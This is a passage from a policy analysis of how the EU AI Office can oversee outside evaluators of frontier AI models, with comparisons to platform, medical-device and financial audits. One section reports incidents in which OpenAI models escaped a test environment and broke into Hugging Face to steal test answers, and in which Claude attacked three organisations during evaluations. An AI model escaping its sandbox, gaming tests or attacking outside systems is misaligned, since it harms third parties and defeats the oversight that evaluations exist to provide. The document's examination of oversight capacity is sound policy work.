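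Better contracts could make evaluators less timid even before anyone sets up a fund. At a minimum, contracts should follow Apollo's rule that the fee must not depend on the result. They should also give evaluators the right to publish their conclusions, and they should cover several releases so that a lab cannot drop an evaluator after the first unwelcome report. A two-year contract covering every flagship model would do much to reduce the fear that Bauer-Kahan described.

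Few evaluators can insist on such terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should therefore require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The AI Office could achieve part of this without a new law, because the Code already requires contractual safeguards for an evaluator's independence. The Office could ask to see the contract and object if the lab can end it whenever it dislikes a finding.

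## Whether the European Commission can check the evaluators' work

An evaluator's contract shows how free the evaluator was to report a danger. To find out whether the evaluator missed one, AI Office staff have to understand its tests and sometimes repeat them. The Commission has strong legal powers to do this, but only about 40 people to use them on the most capable models.

### From information requests to market bans

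*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a lab to hand over documents and other information about its compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. A company that builds products on a lab's model can file a complaint, which may lead to such a request.

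Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before requesting access, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the lab about its internal tests and safeguards.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a lab to meet its obligations, add safeguards or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. A lab can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case without a formal finding against them. Commitments could work well for outside evaluations. For example, a lab that gave its biology evaluator four days could commit to giving the next one 20 business days.

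All three powers apply to the lab, so the AI Office has to ask the lab for an evaluator's test records. But the Code forbids labs from storing evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without permission, so the lab might not have the transcripts. Evaluators can volunteer them, but it would be better if every evaluation contract required the evaluator to give its records to the AI Office on request.

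Evaluators can also approach the Office themselves. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of GPAI models, presumably including evaluators whose findings a lab has left out of its Model Report.

### The rules on access and experts

Detailed rules for these evaluations have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under its own regulation, the European Commission may demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can demand any access that the lab's own employees have, which few outside evaluators have ever had.

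The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, which matters because a slow connection limits how many runs an evaluator can finish. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the simulated network Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, or roughly 1,300 tokens a second. At a tenth of that speed, the same run would take more than six days, and an evaluator running them one after another could complete only four in four weeks.

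The lab may have to switch off any logging of what the Commission does with the model. Otherwise its engineers could read the prompts, work out what the Commission suspected and prepare a defence before the evaluation ended.

The Commission can appoint experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from its scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, but the regulation does not say that such a contract disqualifies the expert. If the Commission excluded everyone who had one, it would lose many of the specialists who know how to do the work.

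Labs may object to an expert but have no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the lab's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, or if it has serious doubts about the expert's independence or security.

In the earlier example, the Model Report gives the lab's result of 52% on laboratory troubleshooting and its outside evaluators' result of 35%. Suppose the AI Office wants to know why they differ. The lab might take five weeks to supply the records. The Office might then take two weeks to study them, two to consult the Board and obtain access, and four to run its own tests. By the end of these 13 weeks, a lab that releases four models a year will have released its next one.

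A fine would take longer still, because the Commission must give the lab at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. But it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, and two conflicting test scores would hardly be enough.

### How many people the AI Office has

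News reports seem to contradict each other on the size of the team. On 31 July 2026, AP reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies. The Croatian news site tportal, citing Politico, reported that 37 officials would supervise the most powerful models.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports figures from a Commission official that largely explain the difference between Politico's and AP's accounts. The AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the safety unit and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit. The Commission had also proposed 38 additional posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politico was therefore counting the existing safety unit. AP's figure matches the proposed posts, although its report made them sound like people about to start work.

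Other counts of the safety unit's staff differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives 36, while Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that there were more than 40. Most of the staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Cybersecurity expertise is more useful for judging a simulated cyberattack than an evaluation of biological weapons risks.

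The members of the European Parliament who follow the Act have long considered the team too small. Axel Voss wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone, and the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise GPAI models by 2030. The two units currently have 72. Even if all 38 new posts went to them, they would have 110.

### Why recruitment has been slow

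Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in 2025 that the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. METR's highest advertised salary a year later was more than four times the top of that range. Applicants must also be EU citizens, and the Office faces political pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

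The safety unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December 2025 that the job would go to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. According to tportal, he has a doctorate in neuroscience but had not worked directly on AI safety. This may not be a serious problem if the people under him know how to test models. Simon Möller, who leads the technical work on AI safety, came from Google. Wout Schellaert, who had evaluated models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 but has already left.

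The European Commission also took a long time to fill the post of lead scientific adviser, whose work includes model testing. Applications closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, until July 2026.

The Office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. The Next Web mentions external evaluators who already work for the Office, and it can hire more through procurement. But its permanent staff still have to write the contracts and notice if the work is poor. The Act requires notified bodies to have staff who can judge their subcontractors' results, and it would be odd if the Commission lacked such staff.

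### The Scientific Panel

The panel has 60 independent experts, appointed for renewable two-year terms. According to the European Commission, they advise on how to evaluate and classify models and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. A formal alert gives the Office a reason to open its own evaluation, even if the lab has answered every question.

Unlike the Office's staff, panel members do not have to be EU citizens, so the Commission has access to people it could not employ. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, the American founder of AVERI. However, most members work at universities, and few could easily take a month away from their other work to test a model.

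Some also have ties to the organisations whose work they might check. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, which agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. He would be a poor choice to judge outside evaluations of OpenAI's models, and perhaps also evaluations by Apollo's competitors. As the labs hire more evaluators, the Commission will have to exclude its best-informed advisers more often.

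The panel first met in the summer of 2026. On 9 October it held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control and on how well people can still monitor what models do.

### The British comparison

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more specialists than the AI Office but no law to enforce. The AISI staffing and funding figures below come from Transformer's 2025 report, which quotes early budgets calculated by the Center for Future Generations, a think tank.

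| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145, including 38 in the safety unit (July 2026) | About 250, including about 90 technical staff (August 2025) |
| Early funding | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Nationality rules | EU citizens only | Nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs |
| Power to demand access | Since August 2026 | None |
| Access to Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 | None | Had tested it |

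AISI's staff can spend five months building a test such as Zero Energy. The AI Office would struggle to do the same while also answering complaints, reading Model Reports and preparing legal cases. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025.

AISI's weakness is that a lab can refuse it access. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had tested an earlier Mythos model only months before, so even a very capable public evaluator with a good record cannot count on getting access.

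### How the Commission has used its powers

In the spring of 2026, the Commission also had to rely on AI labs' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, whose abilities had alarmed security experts. But the Commission could not say whether it would get access, and its spokesperson would not say whether it had asked. Anthropic later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos.

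The Commission has been able to demand access since 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak reported them on the 26th. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had ignored informal approaches. Another set, sent to some of the most advanced developers, contained questions about safety and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not published these developers' answers.

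Incidents that summer gave the AI Office its first big case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal test answers. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test, giving the model access to the real internet.

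Irregular's mistake shows that regulators may need to check an evaluator's security as well as its results. The Commission learned of OpenAI's incident from the company's blog, according to Brando Benifei, a leading member of the European Parliament on AI. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can question Anthropic about what went wrong but cannot compel Irregular to answer.

In October, after advice from the scientific panel, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It received their replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested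 information and was studying the replies.

The companies may argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. KultureGeek points out that Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development. If the companies won this argument, the Commission might have no power over accidents during outside evaluations before release, even though the Code requires many of those evaluations.

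Proceedings in December or January would come four or five months after the powers took effect, which would be a respectable pace. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, within months of the main duties taking effect, but it had a larger and more experienced team then. It issued no fines in the first year, but he believes the early cases persuaded other platforms to take the law more seriously.

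American pressure may make the Commission more cautious. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape later enforcement for years, and that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

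### Proposals for a European team

Hungary wants the EU to create a Frontier AI Safety Team. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, told the Hungarian news agency MTI that EU experts would take part in developing and testing the most advanced models, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow down or stop work on a model. Hungary also wants a group of independent evaluators who have passed security checks in advance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

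Checking evaluators in advance is more useful in the short run than a power to halt development. Security clearances can take months, and if the Commission began them only after a warning, it could lose much of the time it has for an evaluation. A power to halt development would probably require a new law, because the Act exempts most work done before a model reaches the market. It would also require people with enough judgement to stop a project worth billions, and the AI Office has already had difficulty hiring people to assess such projects.

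Finland and Estonia wrote to other EU governments in November that Europe needed an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and a plan for responding to serious AI incidents. EU leaders then discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November and agreed to return to it on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reported that several ministers called for international cooperation on AI safety at a meeting on 1 December, while Germany and Poland also stressed the need to catch up and invest.

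The Commission has promised a blueprint for "structured access" to frontier models. The blueprint could save weeks in each case if it settles the technical and security arrangements before a dispute begins.

### Whether the regulator needs its own evaluators

One could argue that the Commission does not need many evaluators of its own. The lab has to show that it complies, and the Commission can demand more evidence until it is satisfied. No permanent team could include a leading specialist in every risk, so it makes sense to call on outside experts when a case requires them.

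Martino Lena adds that some of the choices behind an evaluation are not technical. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals to answer as successes, assuming that the model had the ability to answer. This makes OpenAI less likely to miss a danger and more likely to exaggerate one. Another lab might count refusals as failures, which would make its model look safer even if the two models were identical.

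If a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, refuses 30 and gets 30 wrong, its score is 70% by OpenAI's method and 40% by the other. Martino Lena therefore proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the choices like this that labs have to make, and that each lab disclose what it chose and why. An official with no experience of testing models could then see that the two scores were not comparable.

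Disclosure would help less with mistakes the evaluator hasn't noticed, such as poor prompts or a broken tool. Only someone who has run similar tests is likely to read a transcript and suspect that the model could have done better. Experts on call could do this, but the Office must first know to call them. Many of these experts also come from the small group of organisations whose work they would be checking.

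The Commission therefore needs some evaluators of its own, though far fewer than it would need to replace the outside ones. By the earlier estimate, the Code might require 128 outside evaluations a year. If two people spent a week reviewing each one, the reviews would take 256 person-weeks. Repeating six of the evaluations in full, as proposed earlier for an auditor of auditors, would take another 96. The total, 352 person-weeks, would require about eight people, or two for each of the four compulsory risks. If the Commission did all 128 evaluations itself, it would need about 45 people, which is more than its whole safety unit has.

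Eight people are about a fifth of the unit, so the Office could probably spare them if it made this work a priority and had the right specialists. Repeating only six evaluations would still be a deterrent, because if the Office picked them at random, an organisation that did 16 of the 128 would have about a 56% chance of having at least one repeated.

It is less clear whether the Office may check evaluations at random. A routine spot check might count as an investigation of systemic risks, which Article 92 allows, but a lab with a clean report could well dispute that. When the Code is next revised, the Office could avoid this dispute by asking signatories to accept random checks.

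## What a shortage of evaluators does to the credibility of regulation

Even if the Commission repeats a few evaluations each year, it will have to take most on trust. So will the companies that build products on the models. A favourable report deserves more trust if its author is good at finding flaws.

### What a clean report is worth

Regulation that relies on audits is credible only if a clean report is evidence of safety, which it is only if the auditor would probably have found any serious flaw. When good auditors are scarce, more of the work goes to teams with less skill or less time, and these teams miss more serious flaws. Their clean reports are therefore weaker evidence of safety, and regulatory decisions based on them are less credible.

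Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 new models still have a serious flaw after their labs' own tests, such as an overlooked ability to help with biological weapons. Suppose also that auditors raise a false alarm about 5% of the 900 sound models.

Auditors who catch 90% of the flaws will clear 10 flawed models and 855 sound ones. The chance that a cleared model is flawed is then 10/865, or about 1.2%. Auditors who catch only 30% will clear 70 flawed models and the same 855 sound ones, which leaves a chance of 70/925, or about 7.6%. In general, if *p* is the share of flawed models, *d* the share of flaws that auditors catch and *f* the share of sound models they wrongly flag, the risk that remains after a clean report is:

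*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If *d* were as low as *f*, the risk would still be 10% and the audit would have been pointless.

The weaker auditors' alarms are also less reliable. The better auditors raise 135 alarms, of which 90 (two in three) are correct. The weaker ones raise 75, of which 30 (two in five) are correct. A lab that disputes an alarm from a weaker auditor will be right more often than not.

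Readers often can't tell a strong auditor from a weak one. If each kind writes half the reports, a clean report leaves a risk of about 4.5%, and a reader who doesn't know which kind wrote it has to apply that figure either way. Strong auditors then get less credit than they deserve, and labs have less reason to pay for them. A shortage can therefore damage the credibility of evaluators who do excellent work.

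These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured what share of dangerous abilities any AI evaluator finds. Blind tests with planted flaws could provide a rough estimate. Without that estimate, the AI Office cannot know whether the risk remaining after a clean report is closer to 1% or 8%.

### When a weak audit is worse than none

A weak audit is still useful if everyone treats it as weak, since a 7.6% risk is better than 10%. It does harm when people take it for a strong one. Suppose the AI Office insists on extra safeguards for any model with more than a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and that these safeguards prevent harm from half of the flawed models. For the same 1,000 models, the results would be:

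- With no audits, every model gets the safeguards, and 50 of the 100 flawed models cause harm.
- With weak audits that the Office reads correctly, labs fix 30 models and the other 70 flawed ones get the safeguards, so 35 cause harm.
- With weak audits that the Office takes for strong ones, labs fix 30 models, but the Office drops the safeguards for the rest and all 70 cause harm.

In this example, misreading an audit is worse than having no audit if the auditors catch fewer than half of the flaws. Labs benefit from the misreading because "independently tested" sounds equally good in a press release whether the test took four days or four months. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes the algorithmic audit as "ill-defined and inexact", and this vagueness makes such claims hard to challenge.

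### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies hire their own auditors and must publish the reports. The first 19 reports came out at the end of 2024. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them, as Albert (2025) found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* These firms have plenty of staff, but the auditors lacked an agreed standard and, apparently, the willingness to judge without one.

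The problem was most obvious with Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, much as Article 55 of the AI Act does for models. For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors declined to give an opinion on the central duties because the Commission was already investigating them. The auditors' industry group had recommended this, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence the auditors had not seen. Albert suspects the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

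Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY left 14 provisions out of its audit of Facebook. He found no legal justification for these omissions, which were in the same areas where regulators already suspected a problem.

Holznagel also criticises how the auditors handled the provisions they did examine. EY generally judged Facebook against the wording of the law and Facebook's own definitions of vague terms, and its contract ruled out legal interpretation. Auditors apparently did little broad testing of the platforms, and all three large firms stated that they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms. Non-profits had complained that when Facebook and Instagram users chose a feed not based on profiling, as the law allows, the setting did not last, but EY's audits did not raise this as a problem. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that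 the auditors of eight platforms varied significantly in how they documented compliance with one rule, on labelling commercial content. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined all 19 reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

The exception was X, whose auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry group's advice. FTI was the only auditor to give a negative opinion on the systemic risk duties. Among other things, X had claimed to have assessed the risks of its data use separately but did not produce the assessment. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. Whatever its motive, X was legally free to replace a strict auditor with one it could expect to be milder, as factories in Gujarat could.

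The published statistics obscure some of this. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports negative opinions on 11% of individual obligations in the first year and 6% in the second. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, regards this as a steady improvement. But the shares of positive and negative opinions add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out the obligations on which an auditor reached no conclusion. If a platform fails 11 of 100 obligations and its auditor declines to judge five of those 11, its failure rate falls to 6 in 95 even though the platform has changed nothing.

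The overall verdicts are even less informative. In the second year, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall verdict, including Wikipedia, which had the highest share of negative opinions on individual obligations, and X, which by then had none. X's overall verdict was negative because of the number of open investigations.

Clearer criteria have partly fixed this. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and most companies now compare their practices with them, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. FTI, which by then also audited Pornhub and AliExpress, rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking every visitor's age. It also found that AliExpress, which rated its own fraud risk as "very low", had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe goods were effective enough.

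The audits still have gaps, however. In the 2026 reports, Deloitte excluded seven potential risks from its audit of the online shop Shein because of open investigations. The European Commission has had to fill such gaps itself, and by January 2026 it had opened 15 investigations and fined X €120 million. Its rules for these audits do describe them as only one of several sources for regulators.

Evaluators of AI models have less excuse for such gaps, because they measure what a model can do, and an open investigation does not change whether a model can break into a company network. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it should make clear that outside evaluations must continue. An auditor's mistakes are, however, harder for outsiders to catch in AI. Anyone with a phone can check whether a setting on Instagram lasts, so non-profits can find what an auditor missed,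 but nobody outside the lab can check a model before release unless the lab gives them access.

### Medical devices and the missing notified bodies

The EU ran short of notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices, after the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 tightened the rules. Notified bodies needed a new designation before they could certify anything under the regulation, and only 18 had one by 2020, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) by Team-NB, their association. Team-NB (2023) recalled that by the end of 2021 it was clearly impossible to recertify every device on the market by the deadline of 26 May 2024. In October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices*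 (2026).

Enforcing the deadline would have left hospitals without products they relied on. The European Commission (2023) warned of shortages of life-saving devices and proposed extending the transition until 2027 or 2028, depending on device type. Lawmakers agreed in March 2023. The new deadline for the riskiest devices is 31 December 2027, according to In Compliance Magazine's *EU Commission Updates MDR/IVDR Transitional Provisions*.

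More notified bodies alone would not have solved the problem. One of the EU's reasons for the extension, reproduced by EU Monitor, was that many manufacturers, especially smaller ones, were not ready to show that they complied. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025) reports that manufacturers account for 58% of the time a certification takes and notified bodies for 42%. A notified body that worked twice as fast would therefore shorten an 18-month certification by less than four months. The most common reason for refusing an application was that it was incomplete. AI labs could cause similar delays by giving evaluators access late or leaving out documents.

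The number of notified bodies grew to 52 in 2025, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). By February 2026 they had issued 18,010 certificates for 32,898 applications, though one application can lead to several certificates. The legal requirement had created the capacity, but the number of bodies took five years to nearly triple, and the new rules were costly. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026) cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product range to cope with the rules.

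EU lawmakers seem to have learned from this. Under the Cyber Resilience Act (2024), which covers the cybersecurity of digital products, member states must strive to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026 that companies do not have to wait for an assessment. The AI Office could set a similar target for the number of evaluators for each of the Code's four compulsory risks.

Extra time is a much more dangerous remedy for AI than for medical devices. A hip implant that stays on sale under an old certificate has usually been in patients for years, so doctors know roughly how often it fails, but a new flagship model has no such record. The extension for the riskiest devices also lasts about 43 months, long enough for a lab that releases four models a year to release 14.

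### Financial audits and their inspectors

The auditors of listed companies have detailed standards, professional exams and more than a century of practice, and inspectors still find serious gaps in their work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that Brundage and colleagues took as their model for an "auditor of auditors", reviews a selection of audits every year and publishes the results for each firm. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of reviewed audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion:

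| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These figures overstate how often a typical audit is deficient, because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), only 12 of the 64 reviewed audits were picked at random. None of those 12 had a serious deficiency, and neither did the 12 random picks from 2024. Even with no serious deficiencies in 24 audits, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 12%.

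A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts are wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, points out that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. But PCAOB inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures without having direct access to the company's books.

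Public inspection is the usual remedy for weak audits. It lets a company's directors see which audit firms do poor work, and it gives those firms a reason to improve. But the improvement can reverse. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026) reports that, among inspectorates worldwide, the share of reviewed audits with at least one finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 35% in 2025. Good work in one part of the profession also doesn't guarantee good work in another. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the PCAOB found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025.

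The inspector can also weaken. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, although the earlier trend pointed to a rate between 14% and 17%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains the drop. In the meantime, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but offers no direct proof because the process is confidential. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so the figures are now much less useful as a measure of the auditors.

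This is a serious objection to relying on a similar inspectorate for AI. Such a body would need a budget and a board that a new government could not easily replace, and it should publish enough about each inspection for others to check its conclusions.

The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. PCAOB inspectors can check an auditor's file against a detailed rulebook, which frontier evaluations lack. But the Commission, unlike the PCAOB, can demand access to the model and repeat the test to find out whether the evaluator was wrong, as well as whether it was careless.

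### Four responses to a shortage

When there are too few good evaluators, regulators can delay releases, accept weaker evaluations, exempt some labs from evaluation, or reserve the evaluators for the riskiest models. Suppose labs want to release 100 models in a year, 10 of them have a serious flaw, and good evaluators have time for 50. Assume the evaluators catch 90% of the flaws in the models they evaluate, or 30% if they spread their time over all 100, and that labs fix every flaw the evaluators find.

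| Response | Flawed models released, on average | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay every model until a good evaluator is free | 1 | Half the models wait at least a year |
| Accept weaker evaluations of all models | 7 | Nobody can rely on a clean report |
| Excuse labs that find no evaluator | 5.5 | Half the models get no outside check |
| Evaluate only the 50 riskiest | 2.8, if they include 8 of the 10 flawed ones | Someone has to know which are the riskiest |

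In theory, delay is the safest option. It also gives labs the best reason to pay for training new evaluators, since the shortage costs them sales. But if the number of evaluators stays the same, the queue grows by 50 models a year. Labs might stop offering their newest models in the EU, and politicians would face the same pressure that moved the deadline for medical devices. A delay also does nothing about models that a lab uses internally.

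Weaker evaluations are the most dangerous option in this example. They would do better than excusing half of the labs only if the hurried evaluators caught more than 45% of the flaws and readers knew how weak the reports were. They are also the most tempting option, because nobody has to wait and every lab can show a report. And they are the hardest to notice, because deadlines get shorter and evaluators less experienced without anyone deciding that they should.

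The Code excuses a lab from outside evaluation if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The advantage is that the AI Office knows which models have had no outside check and can ask for wider safety margins. But a lab that can easily be excused has little reason to help end the shortage.

The Code also rations outside assessments to some extent by exempting models similar to earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum would go further and let developers fit the timing and depth of these assessments to the risk, the model, its intended use and the assessor's qualifications. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it lets labs decide how closely outsiders examine them. The ranking of models by risk also has to be accurate. If the 50 models chosen were no riskier than the rest, 5.5 flawed models would get through, as many as if the AI Office had excused labs at random.

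The AI Office could choose models to evaluate much as the PCAOB chooses audits, with perhaps 40 of the 50 evaluations going to the models it considers riskiest and the other 10 to models picked at random. Labs could then never be sure that a supposedly minor model would escape evaluation, and the random results would show whether the risk ranking worked. For the few flagship models each year that clearly exceed everything before them, a delay of some weeks seems reasonable to get a good evaluation, because a weak one would leave most of the risk in place.

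### Whether a legal duty improves audits

More evaluators would make these choices easier, but whether the law can produce good ones by requiring audits is disputed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines for policymakers warn that legal mandates invite minimal compliance. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the guidelines, raised the same concern in the Californian debate and told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors may then struggle to win the support they need to change a company more deeply. The guidelines also recommend that audits examine incentives inside AI companies, and list expertise ranging from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety. An audit that broad would need even more specialists than the Code's evaluations do.

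The platform audits support the warning. Platforms hired auditors every year, as the law required, but many auditors checked whether a risk assessment existed rather than whether it was right. Voluntary testing can be just as superficial. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries that companies test their models mainly to reassure the public, and believes strong legal requirements can prevent this.

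These views can be reconciled, because the minimum a lab must do depends on what the law demands. A four-day test could satisfy a duty to "involve an external evaluator", but not one that specifies 20 business days, fine-tuning and the evaluator's right to publish. Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce argued in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* that companies respond very quickly to incentives and will probably achieve safety if someone clearly defines it. Nobody has yet defined it for dangerous abilities, so for now the law should set the conditions of the test rather than a pass mark.

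Supporters of mandatory audits also reply that a profession needs customers before it can grow. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* finds that demand for independent AI assurance is lower than its value warrants, partly because companies underestimate their risks. The growth in notified bodies for medical devices shows that a legal requirement can create a supply of assessors, though slowly.

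Demand for evaluators can also arise without a legal mandate. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and that association became the first TÜV. An AI lab that only needs a report has reason to look for a lenient evaluator, but if it had to pay for the damage its models caused, it would, like an insurer, have reason to look for a strict one.

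Even an imperfect audit can expose a false claim. An evaluator that finds only 30% of flaws gives weak reassurance, but a lab that knowingly hides a flaw still has a 30% chance of being caught. If it does so in five releases and the evaluations are independent, its chance of being caught at least once is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. For example, FTI exposed that X's data assessment was missing by asking to see it, which required no special insight into algorithms.

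This deterrent works only if the evaluator can publish its findings and the lab cannot easily replace it. X could easily replace its auditor, and its next audit contained no negative opinion on any individual obligation.
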